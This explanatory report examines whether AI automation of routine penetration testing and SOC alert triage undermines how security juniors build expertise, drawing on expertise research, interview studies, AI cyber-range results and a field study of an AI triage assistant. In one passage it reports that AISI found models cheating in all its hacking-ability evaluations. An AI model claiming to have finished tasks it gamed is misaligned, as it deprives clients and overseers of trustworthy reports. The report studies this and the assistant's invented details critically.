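# How security experts learn their craft when routine entry-level tasks are automated

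## The concern and the argument behind it

Organisations protect their computer systems mainly by paying some specialists to attack them and others to watch them. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts, the warnings that detection software produces when activity matches a rule. Newcomers to both kinds of work have usually started with the repetitive tasks and learned the trade by doing them. AI now does much of that work, and some researchers and practitioners fear that the people who would have learned from it will never become experts.

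### A junior's week

A junior at a small company that sells vulnerability assessments and penetration tests might start with an assessment, a broad sweep of a client's systems for known weaknesses. The junior lists the machines that the client exposes to the internet, then runs tools that check each one against databases of published vulnerabilities and common configuration errors. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional testers for *Understanding Hackers' Work* and found that an assessment typically takes one person two to four days. A full penetration test goes deeper into a single target and takes one or two people five to ten days. Testers do most of it by hand, but two of the interviewees called even this work "catalog-based" because its narrow scope lets them follow a structured plan.

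Tests from a fixed list are checklist tasks, meaning security tasks whose steps somebody has set in advance. In exploratory testing, the tester has no such list and follows their own sense of what looks wrong.

On Thursday the junior moves to the SOC for alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless or needs further investigation. For example, an alert might show that an office computer has contacted a suspicious address. The junior checks the address against several services that track malicious ones, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, matches that machine to a registered device, and matches the device to a person. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, recorded this sequence at a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts. Much of a shift consisted of copying values from one browser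 tab into the next and waiting. Judging whether an intruder was really there took a small fraction of the time. The junior also has a playbook for each type of incident, a written procedure with the steps in order. On Friday the junior writes up the closed alerts and the assessment.

Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, gives the usual explanation of what beginners learn from routine tasks: after working the same phishing lure dozens of times, they know what normal looks like and so notice when something isn't. Some of that knowledge is about base rates, or how common something is in a given setting, such as how often a certain alert is harmless on one network. Some of it is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace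 and asked for a verdict and a reason. The verdicts were right in 83 per cent of cases, but correct reasons were rare. This could reflect tacit knowledge, but it could also mean that the employees had learned which answer is usually right and little else, so the result alone doesn't show that they had expert judgement.

### The concern and where it comes from

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that if AI performs all the basic vulnerability scans, ticket triage and log analysis, the industry destroys the "training-grounds for creating future senior experts". They warn of a generation of "script-kiddies", hackers' slang for people who run tools they do not understand. Such people could operate a powerful AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools) but could not work out why it had failed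 or solve a problem that was beyond it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it or against one's own evidence, would add to the danger, because a human who approves each of the agent's steps may approve a destructive one. Happe and colleagues present these harms as a risk, and their evidence comes from medicine and from studies of AI use in general. It includes no measurements of security staff.

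They trace the idea to Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began by noting that designers automate every task they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including the duty to take over when the machine fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But physical skills deteriorate without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while one who is out of practice may make it swing back and forth around the target.

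Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge held that this knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. From this she drew the point that Happe and colleagues quote. The people monitoring the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which no one could expect the next generation of operators to have. Bainbridge reported this as "some concern", a forecast about people who had not yet started work.

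### Four premises

To get from automated triage to a shortage of experts, four things have to be true:

1. Routine work builds the eye for anomalies.
2. AI takes that work away from juniors.
3. Nothing replaces the practice.
4. Organisations will still need human experts.

The four claims can be tested separately, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent.

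The careers of senior analysts are weak evidence that routine work teaches people to spot anomalies, even if the link seems obvious to them. They once sorted alerts, but so did colleagues who never improved. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), who consulted staff of a commercial SOC for *Toss If Perishable*, describe playbooks as rigid procedures that leave little room for reasoning. Analysts who cannot move past them often stagnate, burn out and eventually leave. A proper test of whether routine work builds this skill would compare how well staff who had done different amounts of it perform the task with the automated tool switched off.

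Whether AI takes the work away depends on what it automates. *REFINE* (2026) describes an agent that dismisses harmless alerts by itself but must let no real threat through. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst. Both count as automated triage, but only the first removes the junior's chance to judge, because the junior never sees the dismissed alerts. In penetration testing, Happe and colleagues report that AI agents had matched junior testers by 2025 and were on commercial sale by March 2026.

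Even the people who raised the alarm suggest ways to replace the lost practice. Happe and colleagues want governments to build "deliberate substitute pathways" because they think individual employers mostly cannot. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practise on a simulator. She also recognised that no one can program a simulator with a fault that no one has thought of. Training for unknown faults therefore has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. The premise that nothing replaces the practice is partly a prediction about what employers and governments will choose to pay for, and they could make it false.

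The premise that human experts will still be needed depends most on how AI develops. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give loan officers as an example of a job where the old expertise isn't missed, because algorithms have largely replaced their judgement and made decisions fairer and faster at lower cost. They attach two conditions to such replacements. Circumstances should be unlikely to change in ways that make the algorithm obsolete, and people should keep supervising it. Security fits the first condition badly, since attackers change their methods to evade detection. But if agents come to handle new attacks better than people do, a shortage of human experts would matter much less, and the progress of 2025 and 2026 makes that a serious possibility. Keeping a human overseer anyway would be difficult, because, as Bainbridge points out, a person cannot check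 in real time a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. Years of alert triage may not be the best preparation for that job.

### Skill loss and missed skill formation

This debate often conflates two kinds of damage. Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person already had. Missed skill formation is the failure to acquire an ability for lack of the practice that builds it. Bainbridge described both the former operator whose hand has become clumsy, a case of skill loss, and the recruit who never ran the plant, a case of missed skill formation. Happe and colleagues also treat the two under separate headings, but then blur them by warning that AI "may erode the cybersecurity skills of future professionals", who have not yet acquired those skills.

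The difference affects what evidence is needed. Suppose a company tests ten experienced penetration testers without AI, gives them an AI agent for a year, tests them again without it, and finds that they miss more. That would be skill loss, but it would not show whether a recruit who starts with the agent ends up worse than one who starts without it, because the experienced testers had built their understanding before the agent arrived. To find that out, the company would have to train two similar groups of recruits, one with the agent and one without, and compare their unaided performance. Even if the recruits trained with the agent did worse, that would not show that experienced testers lose skill, because recruits might learn less when a machine supplies the answers while experienced testers who use the same machine lose nothing.

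Evidence that experienced analysts are keeping their skills also doesn't show whether beginners are developing theirs. The SOC staff whom Hahn and colleagues consulted said that an analyst who changes jobs soon forgets the features of a particular tool, but keeps the ability to approach an incident, pick out the data that matter and connect the evidence. This is their observation, and nobody has measured it. If they are right, experienced staff could work alongside AI for years with little visible decline, and managers could conclude that the tools do no harm while new staff were failing to develop that lasting ability to reason about incidents.

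Refresher sessions may be enough for someone whose skill has faded, but someone who never acquired it needs the whole course of practice.

### What practice has to provide

The claim about routine work depends on how intuition develops, the subject of Kahneman and Klein's paper. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. They cite one estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Interviewers identified the cues by taking the nurses through specific cases.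 Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a later project turned the findings into a training programme for new nurses. Tacit knowledge can therefore be taught, at least in part, once someone has put it into words.

This kind of recognition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Burning buildings meet the first condition because they usually show early signs of collapse, but share prices do not, because any public sign of a rise would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues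 to confirm his hunches but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

People cannot tell by introspection which sort of intuition they have. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, and that it is safer to examine the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

Research on practice reaches a similar conclusion. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, reviewed about a century of studies and listed four requirements for effective learning: a motivated learner, a task that suits what the learner already knows, immediate and informative feedback, and repetition. They used "deliberate practice" to mean activities that a teacher designs to improve particular aspects of performance, and distinguished it from paid work,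 in which people rely on methods they trust because mistakes have serious consequences. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of which test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter gets several hundred attempts. Ericsson and colleagues also cite typesetters who were still performing far below their potential after about ten years of daily repetition. Once a bonus rewarded better work, they improved by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks.

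Researchers dispute how much deliberate practice contributes to performance. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, respond to a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which it accounted for only 14 per cent of the differences in performance, and for less than 1 per cent in the professions. They object that the analysis counted many activities that were never deliberate practice. Using stricter criteria, they estimate 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after correcting for imprecise measurement. They call it "naïve practice" when people simply carry out a job as its demands arise. A shift that junior security staff spend clearing a queue looks much more like naïve practice than deliberate practice.

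### A thousand alerts

Analysts can learn little from an alert queue, because successful attacks rarely appear in it. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. About one in ten thousand was connected with a successful attack. At least 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", in which the rule had matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A random sample of a thousand of these alerts would most likely include none from a successful attack.

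Software handles part of such a stream before anyone looks at it, so this example uses a queue with a much higher share of real attacks, ten in a thousand alerts. On a simple count of correct decisions, a junior who closes every alert as harmless without reading it scores 990. A more capable colleague who escalates 48 alerts, including eight of the ten real attacks, scores only 958.

Suppose a senior analyst reviews whatever the juniors pass on, and nobody reopens the alerts they close. A careless junior hears nothing and may take that for success, while a capable one hears 40 times that an alert was harmless and never learns of the two attacks that slipped through. If anything, this teaches people to pass on less. A quiet intruder produces no more feedback than a false alarm, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein mean by a wicked environment. Any feedback that does arrive comes late,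 since investigations at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average after an attack. In the same period, 4 of the 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, so practice on those alerts would not have helped an analyst see them.

The thousand alerts may still teach the junior what is normal. An analyst who traces a strange connection to a routine software update has an answer within minutes, and about half of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' data had an innocent explanation. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites work by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which familiarity with the specific network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. It also describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which some participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52 per cent were real, and others on a set with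 12 per cent. In a later test with 32 per cent, the group trained on 52 per cent caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. If the result carries over to real queues, which contain far fewer threats than either training set, ordinary triage is a reasonable way to learn what harmless activity looks like but a poor way to learn to recognise an attack.

### The case for optimism

If the old apprenticeship taught less than its graduates believe, AI might improve on it. Working through alerts by hand can teach juniors bad habits as easily as it teaches them to spot anomalies. When most alerts mean nothing, analysts skim by severity score, rely too much on the tool's ratings, and write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research. Zorz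 reports that staff who already work with AI mostly welcome it.

If juniors spend most of a shift moving values between browser tabs, an assistant that does this for them could also let them make many more judgements in a day, much as the dedicated pitcher gives the batter more attempts. The assistant might also teach them. Ericsson and colleagues cite education research in which the average student with a personal tutor performed at the 98th percentile of students in conventional classes. Few SOCs could give every junior a human tutor, but an AI system can explain an alert at any hour to anyone who asks. However, the tutors in that research were people, and an assistant built to close tickets quickly has a different purpose from a tutor.

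Bainbridge wrote of the advisory computers of her day that an operator who follows a machine's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'", and the same objection applies here. A junior who reads the evidence and commits to a verdict before seeing the agent's answer practises judgement and gets immediate feedback. Provided the agent is right, that is more than the old queue usually offered. A junior who sees the agent's verdict first and approves it may close just as many alerts but get hardly any practice.

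## Penetration testers: checklists and the sense that something is wrong

Few researchers have studied how penetration testers work, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025). The main evidence on whether checklist tasks teach testers to notice flaws therefore comes from interviews that Happe and Cito published in 2023. Security professionals are wary of discussing their methods with outsiders, so the researchers began with security companies, finalists of public hacking contests and people at conferences, then asked each interviewee to introduce others. They accepted only people with at least four years in IT security and stopped after the twelfth interview, when further interviews no longer added themes. All twelve interviewees were men, most in Central Europe, and their median experience was eight years.

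### What the testers said

Everyone who tested web applications combined a checklist with exploratory testing, in no fixed order. Companies mostly based their checklists on public standards and extended these checklists themselves. Testers who had automated the checklist often let it run while they explored by hand.

To explore an application, testers read its responses and compared them with a mental model of how it should behave. They built this model from earlier jobs and from using the application itself. They then looked for an input that made the application do something unexpected, such as returning a database error after a stray punctuation mark. An error can come from a security flaw, a filter that correctly blocked the input, or an ordinary bug that no attacker could use. Testers decide what to try next based on which of these they think it is.

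One interviewee described this sense as "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". The testers traced it to several kinds of experience:

- earlier penetration tests, where they had seen similar flaws
- capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which players solve prepared hacking puzzles
- former jobs as software developers (one tester looked for the errors he used to make himself)
- repeat clients, whose usual problems they already knew.

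Only the tests and the repeat clients are experience that a junior tester would get at work, and Happe and Cito don't report anyone crediting the checklist part of that experience. The interviewees also thought that spending two or three years in other IT work before entering security helped. Testers can therefore learn some of what normal systems look like by running or building them.

The researchers did not measure how much of a test's time goes to checklist work. Experienced testers told them that they keep using lists because they worry about missing something. One said that his motivation fades after three or four days on the same web application. Checklists, automated scans and review by a second person all guard against the resulting oversights. These testers used the list mainly to avoid missing things, and it could serve that purpose even if it had never taught them anything.

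Happe and Cito warn of selection and survivorship bias in what the testers believe about their intuition. A tester who distrusts file uploads will examine them closely, find flaws there and distrust them even more, while flaws in places he never examines stay hidden. The sample has a similar weakness, since the researchers interviewed only people who had lasted at least four years. The twelve testers disagreed about whether intuition can be learned. One view was that "nobody is born a super hacker", but another said that the best of his peers already behaved like hackers in kindergarten. They did agree that practice improves the skill.

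*A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) draws on interviews from 2018 with 25 people to compare software testers, who look for bugs of all kinds before a product's release, with white-hat hackers, who look for security flaws afterwards. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, largely because their different experience had given them different knowledge of security concepts. If so, a junior who learns only the steps will not find what an experienced hacker finds. But this evidence also consists of people's accounts of their own work.

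### Can one customer see another's invoice?

The web testers told Happe and Cito that they spent most of their time checking whether users could reach data they had no right to see. Suppose an online shop commissions a test and supplies two customer accounts, Anna's and Ben's. The tester logs in as Anna, opens one of her invoices and records the request the browser sends. The tester then sends the same request while logged in as Ben, and the shop should refuse it.

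So far the work is mechanical. A shop with 50 pages and four kinds of user has 200 combinations, and a script could try them all overnight. Interpreting the results is harder. If Ben gets a plain refusal, the page passes. If he gets Anna's full invoice, the shop probably has a flaw, unless the two work for the same firm and the shop lets colleagues share invoices on purpose. Or the page may load without the invoice but show a delivery date, with no sign of whose delivery it is. Happe and Cito give data that a tester cannot clearly assign to one user as an example of the uncertainty that testers routinely face.

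To settle it, the tester has to know the shop's rules about who may see what. If the client hasn't documented these rules, testers infer them by trying things and drawing on experience with similar applications. They can also ask the client, but they avoid this because it takes time.

A novice who does this check fifty times might know the procedure after the first five. They learn more from the other 45 if the checks cover ten applications instead of one online shop, where they would mostly learn that shop's rules. With more applications, they see how access rules vary and where developers tend to forget them, for example when they protect a page but not the download button on it.

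The exercise also depends on feedback. If the novice reports a leak, the client can confirm it or explain why it is harmless. If the novice judges a leaking page safe, probably nobody will notice, and the novice will learn as little from the mistake as a junior SOC analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm. A senior tester who already knew the application could check all fifty answers, making the exercise much more like deliberate practice.

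Automating the requests might therefore help the novice. A script could try all 200 combinations and leave the novice to judge the 15 doubtful answers, which would remove most of the tedium but keep most of the lesson. If an AI agent also judged those 15, the novice would lose the lesson unless they had to commit to a judgment first.

### Scanners and safer websites

Software had taken over many routine tests long before AI agents arrived. All twelve interviewees used ready-made tools. Eight named Nessus, which scans for known vulnerabilities, and seven named Nmap, which maps the machines on a network. Tools also tested for common injection attacks, in which an application wrongly treats a user's input as a command. The main exception was the kind of access check that Anna and Ben illustrate, which Happe and Cito recommended automating because it took so long.

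These tools left testers plenty to interpret. The tools found different things and rarely covered a whole area, so testers ran several on the same target and merged the results by hand. They also checked whether a tool's guess about the target was plausible before using that guess to set up the next scan.

Modern web frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which developers build sites, also changed the work by blocking many attacks by default. Several web testers complained that the injection flaws common ten years earlier had become rare and now served mostly as teaching examples. One said that testing had become boring. Some had moved, or were thinking of moving, into areas with more left to find, such as industrial systems and companies' internal networks. Another tester said that, because of frameworks, testers now looked more for flaws in business logic, the rules of a particular company's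 application, such as who may see an invoice.

As the easy flaws disappeared, the remaining work required more judgement, and testers found other things to practise on. That counts against the idea that automating routine work must end the supply of experts. But nobody seems to have compared testers who entered the field before and after the change, so newcomers may have lost something the interviews could not reveal. The earlier tools also could not carry out a whole test. Several interviewees said that full automation could not replace a penetration tester, and one mocked the idea of a button that produces a finished report.

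### AI agents in 2026

That confidence now looks misplaced. In a 2025 paper, Happe and Cito explain why large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's AI agents, suit the work. More than 90 per cent of the thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft product to manage user accounts, so the same mistakes recur from one network to the next. Much of penetration testing consists of recognising these patterns, and LLMs are good at that. Research on expertise also describes intuition as a form of recognition, which weakens the hope that intuition will protect human testers.

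Several researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve at penetration testing. In 2020 Votipka expected human intelligence to remain necessary for finding vulnerabilities "for the foreseeable future". *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025), a review of 58 studies, called AI-assisted testing "still in its infancy". But 42 of those studies used reinforcement learning, an older technology in which software learns by trial and error, often to find attack routes through a network, and only four used LLMs. By then research prototypes that used LLMs could already match junior testers, and Happe and colleagues report that one of them improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models released around November 2025.

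The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models completed 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months. Models released in spring 2026 exceeded the faster trend.

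AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then introduced harder networks, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models beat it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median cost was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

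The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during an internal evaluation, which takes much more than working through a checklist.

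### If agents do the experts' work too

AISI's test most resembles a red-team exercise, in which testers pursue a set goal inside a company by whatever route works. Red-team exercises were the largest jobs that Happe and Cito recorded, with three or four people working for 30 days or more. Agents therefore took only a year or so to go from matching juniors to doing some of the experts' work.

People who worry about lost practice usually assume that AI will do the easy tasks and leave the hard ones to people who never trained for them. If agents can also do the hard tasks, juniors have even less chance to practise, but the loss matters less because fewer tasks depend on human skill. The strongest evidence that AI can replace junior testers therefore also weakens the claim that organisations will need senior ones.

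The test doesn't settle the matter, because some expert work differs from it. A real red team tries to go unnoticed by the company's defenders, and the simulated network had none. An attacker also needs only one route in, while the client of an ordinary penetration test wants to know about as many flaws as possible. Whether Ben may see Anna's invoice depends on what the shop's owner intended, which may not be written down. An agent could ask the owner, though, so this difficulty may not last.

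Someone also has to check the agents' work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so an agent's claim to have finished a task is weak evidence that it did what the client wanted. Happe and colleagues describe how hard checking can be for the volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used networking tool. As AI-generated reports of security flaws poured in during 2025, the share that proved genuine fell from about 15 to 5 per cent, and the maintainers had to tell real flaws from plausible descriptions of them. In early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports then improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones, which still took expertise to assess. The maintainers have also begun to use AI tools themselves, so some of the checking may pass to AI.

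People planning training have to think further ahead than these results cover. Someone who enters the field at the end of 2026 will reach the interviewees' median of eight years' experience at the end of 2034, and the value of a human expert by then will depend on how much AI has improved.

### One novice and an AI agent

AI agents might also help beginners learn. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes one undergraduate who had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems but had never tried penetration testing or a capture-the-flag contest. Over almost a year, she worked with CAI, an open-source agent that plans an attack on a puzzle and runs the standard tools. After some practice, she attempted five puzzles from the previous year's Austrian national contest. The researchers compared her results with those of 29 people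 who had tried the same contest and answered a survey.

She solved four of the five puzzles. Two took her less time than the survey average, one took slightly more, and one took seven hours against an average of 1.8. She gave up on the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours. She made more attempts than average on every puzzle but spent less time on each attempt.

Schachner and Wachter suggest that this lets a learner explore more strategies and learn at a higher level than the individual commands. That may be right, but many quick attempts could also mean that the agent was guessing while the learner watched. She reported that the agent gave her an overview of a field that had seemed closed to her, and that she could now do beginner tasks alone. She also admitted that she relied on it more when she got stuck, and worried about how much she was learning at those moments.

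The study is best treated as a pilot. It shows that a person with a strong technical background can enter the field with an agent's help and become more confident. It cannot show that the agent taught the learner more than ordinary practice would have, because no similar learner spent the year without one. The researchers also did not test her unaided performance before and after, so the only evidence that she became independent is her own judgement. She was one of the paper's two authors, and the other supervised the thesis it was based on. In the comparison group, only 4 to 18 people gave results for each puzzle, they reported their own times, and some of them may have used AI too.

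Even a single learner could have provided better evidence by solving new puzzles without the agent at the start, middle and end of the year. With ten or twenty learners, researchers could assign half to work without the agent and then give everyone the same unaided test.

The agent's weaknesses may also have helped her. It ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. On the puzzle that took seven hours, it could not use a debugging tool properly, so she had to work out part of the solution by hand. A current agent might solve the same puzzle within minutes, and a beginner would then have to choose to redo it alone to get that practice.

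## Alert triage: a field study of an AI assistant at work

A beginner who solves a hacking puzzle with an agent's help can try it again alone, but a SOC analyst rarely gets to redo an alert because new ones keep arriving. How much a junior analyst can still learn depends on which parts of triage the software takes over.

### One alert by hand

On 6 July 2026, detection software at a large university raised a warning about a machine on the campus network. The machine had opened an encrypted connection to a web address containing four ordinary words joined by hyphens. Addresses of that form belong to a tunnel service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from outside. A student might use a tunnel to show a friend a half-finished website. An attacker might use one to send commands to an infected machine, and the alert named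 a group, BlueAlpha, that does so. Banstola and colleagues reprint the alert with the identifying details removed. An analyst who handles it by hand goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the analyst does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address | Enters it into several services that list malicious addresses | Gathering |
| Internal machine | Searches the central logs for the machine that made the connection | Gathering |
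| Device | Checks which device held that network address at that moment, since the network only lends addresses out | Gathering |
| Owner | Finds the device in the registration records | Gathering |
| Verdict | Decides whether the tunnel is the owner's or an intruder's | Judgement |
| Report | Pastes in the evidence, states the verdict and recommends an action, or none | Gathering, except for the recommendation |

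Gathering information also takes some judgement. Some analysts at this SOC looked up every outside address before they opened the internal logs, while others identified the machine first and stopped as soon as they found an innocent explanation for the traffic, such as a routine software update. An analyst also has to notice when a search comes back empty only because it covered the wrong log. Three analysts estimated that a routine ticket took them 8 to 20 minutes by hand, and one said that an unfamiliar kind could take an hour.

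### The assistant and its users

Students did most of the work in this SOC. Between 10 and 20 worked there at any time, for 10 to 20 hours a week, alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. They usually stayed for one or two years, and the SOC was a place to learn as well as a working security team. Two doctoral researchers from the University of South Florida joined as junior analysts for a 14-month study and designed the assistant around the work they did there.

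The assistant is an AI agent that does the four lookups and then drafts the whole report, including a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's records but cannot change anything or close a ticket. For most of the study it ran on a language model small enough for a single machine inside the SOC, so that no sensitive data left the university. Other analysts could choose to use it from late April 2026, and the researchers analysed the 108 tickets these analysts put through it by the end of July. Six analysts contributed tickets, but three of them handled 100 of the 108.

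In the first four weeks and more, analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The drafts reported the results in words, which a language model can make up, whereas analysts were used to attaching screenshots as proof. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use grew over the following weeks, and in the busiest week analysts ran 65 per cent of the SOC's tickets through the assistant.

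### What the analysts kept

Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91 per cent). They copied 35 drafts essentially word for word, used parts of 63 and wrote the other ten reports themselves. The median overlap between draft and final report was 96.7 per cent, but this measure overstates reuse. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50 per cent, because it described the same incident as the draft.

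They accepted its judgement less often. The final verdict matched the draft in 72 tickets (67 per cent), and analysts kept the recommendation in 74 (69 per cent). In the other 34 they removed the proposed action and recommended none, usually while keeping most of the evidence and analysis. The counts that Banstola and colleagues give imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

| Verdict in the draft | Tickets | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
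|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In 34 of the 36 disagreements, analysts rated the alert less serious than the draft did, and in the other two they rated it more serious. They never overruled any of the 38 drafts that classified an alert as harmless. Those drafts may all have been right, but there is no way to confirm this from the study, because the only person who checked each draft was an analyst who had already read it.

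In seven tickets, the assistant's draft classified an alert as malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the assistant. The alert linked to a known piece of malware as background, and the assistant treated that malware as if it were on the university's machine. The other six could reasonably have been judged either way. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which the analysts took as a reason to close the ticket.

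Banstola and colleagues take such corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. In one ticket, the draft contained an invented web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it had come from. This is good evidence that analysts read the drafts at least some of the time, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the number of errors they missed is unknown. The researchers also note that the SOC had not officially adopted the assistant, so analysts used it at their own risk and had reason to be careful.

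The researchers estimate, mostly from what the analysts said, that the assistant saved its three main users 30 to 50 per cent of their time per ticket. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated that they took 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes estimated for a routine ticket but within the 20 to 30 estimated for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger than these comparisons show. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and they may have picked those it handled well.

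### Fifteen tunnels

The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain in its drafts. Analysts closed 26 of them as harmless, and 15 of those were the tunnel alert. Each of those 15 looks suspicious by itself, and the lookups can't show whether the tunnel belongs to a student or an intruder. But students at this university run their own devices on the network, and the analysts knew it was not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel.

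An example with invented numbers shows why such base-rate knowledge matters. Suppose that intruders cause one in 200 tunnel alerts on this campus, but one in four at a bank that forbids tunnels. In both places the analyst finds that the machine belongs to the finance department, and an intruder's tunnel is ten times as likely as a harmless one to start from such a machine. On campus, this clue raises the odds of an intrusion from 1:199 to 10:199, a probability of about 5 per cent. At the bank, it raises them from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77 per cent. The assistant could find clues of this kind, but none of its tools gave it the base rate.

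It is less clear how the analysts had learned the base rate. They may have learned it from closing earlier tunnel alerts, which would support the idea that routine triage teaches people what is normal. But most of them were also students at the university, and may have known what students do with their computers before they handled any alerts.

This sort of knowledge is also easy to pass on. A senior analyst could simply tell a new recruit or the assistant that students at the university run tunnels. In three tickets, analysts did give the assistant local facts, such as that nothing under the university's own domain was malicious. That would be risky as a general rule, since an intruder can take over a university machine. If the assistant could search old tickets, it could also count how often analysts had closed a given alert as harmless. The analysts' advantage may therefore not last long,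 especially as the assistant's model was small by 2026 standards.

Recognising the rare tunnel that does belong to an intruder is much harder, and the 15 tickets provide no evidence that the analysts could do it. At the invented campus rate, somebody who closed all 15 without looking would have a 93 per cent chance of being right every time. The study had no independent record of which tunnels were harmless, so its results don't show whether the analysts considered each case or had learned that tunnel alerts never matter. The correct verdicts that Moosmann and colleagues recorded don't show this either.

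### Experienced analysts only

The SOC's managers gave access to the assistant only to analysts they considered experienced, to reduce the risk that errors in its drafts would go unnoticed. All of these analysts had worked there for at least six months, and many for a year. They worked 10 to 20 hours a week, so six months was equivalent to about 7 to 13 weeks of full-time work. If the managers were right to trust them, checking the assistant's work on ordinary alerts takes some practice, but not years of it.

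Novices would probably have found the assistant harder to use well. Someone who doesn't know what is normal on the network has little basis for closing an uncertain alert, and even less for overruling a draft that classifies an alert as malicious. The experienced analysts also fixed problems that a beginner might have missed. In 12 tickets, the lookups failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst added the missing information by hand.

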